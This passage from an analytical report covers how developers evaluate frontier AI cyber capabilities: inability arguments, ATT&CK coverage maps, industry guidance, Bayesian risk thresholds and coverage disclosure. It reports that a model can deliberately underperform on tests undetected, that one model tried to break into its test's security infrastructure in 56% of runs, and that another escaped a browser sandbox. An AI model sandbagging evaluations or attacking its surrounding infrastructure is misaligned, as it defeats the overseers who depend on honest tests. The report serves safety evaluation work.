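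Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead. If a developer is 95% confident in each of the seven premises, and the premises are independent, it can be 70% confident that all seven are true. If it is only 60% confident in one of them, the choice of risk models, the total falls to 44%, and extra runs on the existing tasks could not raise it above 60%. If a premise is false, the argument fails to show that the model is safe, but the model isn't necessarily dangerous.

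Some of the premises have also become harder to defend since 2024. Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models of that time could deliberately do badly on a test, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can do this undetected when testers push it to. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) briefly sketches an inability argument but does not claim that such a safety case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

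### When the model has the capability

An inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, fails once the model has shown that ability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

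A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra escaped from a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

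OpenAI didn't mention a coverage map when it explained the decision, and it didn't need one. On ATT&CK, these results would fill only a few cells, such as Exploitation for Privilege Escalation. OpenAI did have to make sure the successes were genuine. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

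Irregular, which tested Astra together with OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In its FrontierCyber suite, models pursue goals on real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), but none in the hardest group. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular's findings and OpenAI's can both be right, because the targets differed. For example, Irregular had switched off the browser sandbox in one challenge, while OpenAI's experts saw Astra escape from a browser sandbox.

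The failures in Irregular's tests don't cancel out the successes in OpenAI's, but they are useful evidence of how far the capability extends. A developer with only Irregular's results might have placed Astra below Critical.

#### Directing safeguards and monitoring

For a model like Astra, a coverage map is mainly useful for deciding what to block and what to watch for. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, uses separate programs to check for misuse, and limits access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

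A high overall refusal rate can hide a weak spot. Suppose a developer tests 200 requests, 20 for each of ten techniques, and the model refuses 183 of them (91.5%). All 17 failures could involve the same technique, in which case the model refused only 3 of the 20 requests for it (15%). Sorting the results by technique would show the developer where to improve the safeguards.

Blank cells should be read differently here than in an inability argument. A developer designing safeguards for a model that has already beaten hardened systems should assume it can also perform the untested techniques.

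OpenAI also wants to stop Astra from attacking systems on its own initiative. It gave models very hard exploit-writing tasks and checked whether they tried to break into the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Developers could label their monitoring rules for such behaviour with the ATT&CK techniques involved, but the warnings about detection products would apply to those rules too.

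Inability arguments may still work for weaker models or for particular kinds of harm. They make little sense for a model like GPT‑6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026 and trained specifically to find and confirm exploitable flaws.

### What the industry asks of developers

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) contains advice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It draws on discussions among the members, so it reflects what they could agree on.

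The Forum says companies should set out clear kill chains, state their assumptions about attackers' skills and resources, and write detailed scenarios that include the attacker, the techniques and the likely damage. It describes ATT&CK as one of the frameworks companies often use for this work.

The Forum is less firm about connecting the threats to the tests, suggesting only that companies "consider" mapping one to the other. Its example of a suitable test is SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix ordinary software bugs. The Forum doesn't ask for a coverage figure, so a company could follow its advice and leave most of ATT&CK untested.

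Instead, the Forum recommends checking whether a model is much better than existing tools at a few tasks that hold attackers up:

- planning attacks, for example by collecting information on targets
- finding unknown software flaws and writing exploits for them
- developing complex malware
- gaining higher privileges, for example by moving through a system
- carrying out a whole attack on a hardened target without help

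Rodriguez and colleagues also concentrated on bottlenecks. Stealing data and keeping access to a machine aren't on the list, although a whole attack could include both. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, but says it is still unclear which combination would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also reports limited agreement on what counts as security best practice, which makes claims about "hardened" targets difficult to compare.

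The Forum wants companies to update their threat models continuously, using new incidents, research and test results. An evaluator who uses a map to choose tests should update the map at the same time. For example, if a company learns that attackers now use AI to search stolen files, it should check whether any task tests AI's ability to do this.

### Attackers' choices and likely harm

Even a complete map of a model's abilities would not show how much harm to expect. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* divides risk assessment into three parts: identifying what could go wrong, estimating how often it would happen, and estimating how bad it would be. Capability tests cover the first part and some of the second. How often attackers would use a model also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more people at once, is easy for beginners to use, or helps them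 avoid detection. The likely harm depends on who the attackers are, whether the model makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people could carry out an attack.

The paper uses phishing emails as an example. Models could already write them well, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing between 2022 and 2023. Writing the emails may never have been the hard part. Or researchers may have tested the wrong skill, because fluent emails may be less useful to some scammers than obviously suspicious ones, which put off everyone except the most gullible.

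These figures are old, and the cases that Google and Anthropic have since recorded show that attackers do use AI for many purposes. The broader argument is still sound, but it is hard to apply before a release, when nobody has used the model. For the most serious harms, a developer can't wait to see what attackers do. It could still add two columns to its map, labelled as forecasts, for how much attackers would gain from each technique and how much harm could follow.

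#### Combining the evidence in a network

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to combine such estimates with test results. They criticise existing thresholds for relying too much on capability tests or narrow scenarios, and recommend Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram that uses probabilities to link uncertain facts, such as whether a model can write convincing phishing emails and whether attackers would use it to do so. New evidence about one fact changes the probabilities of the facts linked to it.

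A small invented example shows where coverage comes in. Before any tests, a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model can carry out a certain kind of attack. If the model has this ability, a broad test suite would reveal it 80% of the time and a narrow suite 40% of the time. If the model lacks the ability, it fails every task. With p as the initial probability and d as the chance that the suite reveals the ability, the rule for updating after a complete failure is

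chance that the model has the ability = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

| Result | Broad suite | Narrow suite |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves a task | 100% | 100% |
| The model fails every task | 8% | 20% |

A success is equally conclusive on either suite, but a failure on the broad suite is much more reassuring than a failure on the narrow one. The developer can then combine the result with other estimates. For example, if there is a 50% chance that attackers would use the ability, the chance of misuse after a failure is 4% with the broad suite and 10% with the narrow one.

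The coverage percentage can't simply replace d. A suite that covers 80% of techniques might miss the ones this attack needs, and estimates of uncatalogued techniques are unreliable. The developer would have to rely partly on expert judgement.

Jackson and colleagues think thresholds should be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain. Goemans and colleagues prefer to describe acceptable risk in words, because connecting test scores to a numerical limit would suggest more precision than anyone can yet achieve. A network may be most useful for comparing options. In the example, the developer can see how much it would gain from broader tests, even if none of the probabilities is accurate enough to base a release decision on.

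### What a coverage statement should disclose

A statement such as "our tests cover 26% of ATT&CK" leaves out most of what a decision-maker needs to know. The invented example below gives the same percentage with enough detail for someone else to judge it.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Catalogue and version | ATT&CK Enterprise, version 20, with 227 techniques |
| Labelling rule | Only techniques that a task requires; two independent labellers, with a kappa of 0.72 before discussion |
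| Exclusions | 27 techniques, with a reason for each |
| Tasks per technique | 60 techniques with at least one task (26%) and 34 with at least two (15%), with a full list |
| Success rates | At least one success for 41 of the 60 techniques, with the number of attempts and successes for each task |
| Test conditions | The tools and token budget the model had, and which tasks had active defences |
| Behaviour that fitted no entry | 12 of 800 observed actions (1.5%), with descriptions |

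The table separates three situations that a single percentage would combine. The model failed at 19 techniques that the suite tested, the developer excluded 27 for stated reasons, and the remaining 140 are simply untested. It also shows how hard the testers tried before they recorded a failure.

Every percentage also needs a clear numerator. In its table of prompts, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* divides the number of prompts for each tactic by a count of techniques. For Collection, 17 prompts and 109 techniques give 15.6%. All 17 prompts could be about the same technique, so this figure should not be read as the share of techniques covered.

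If the details would reveal an unfixed flaw, the developer could publish only the totals and show vetted reviewers the rest, as with biological tests. The statement should also have a date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that developers of safety-critical systems maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. If a coverage statement is part of that case, the developer should revise the statement when MITRE changes the catalogue, when the model gains new tools, or when a real attack involves something the tests left out.
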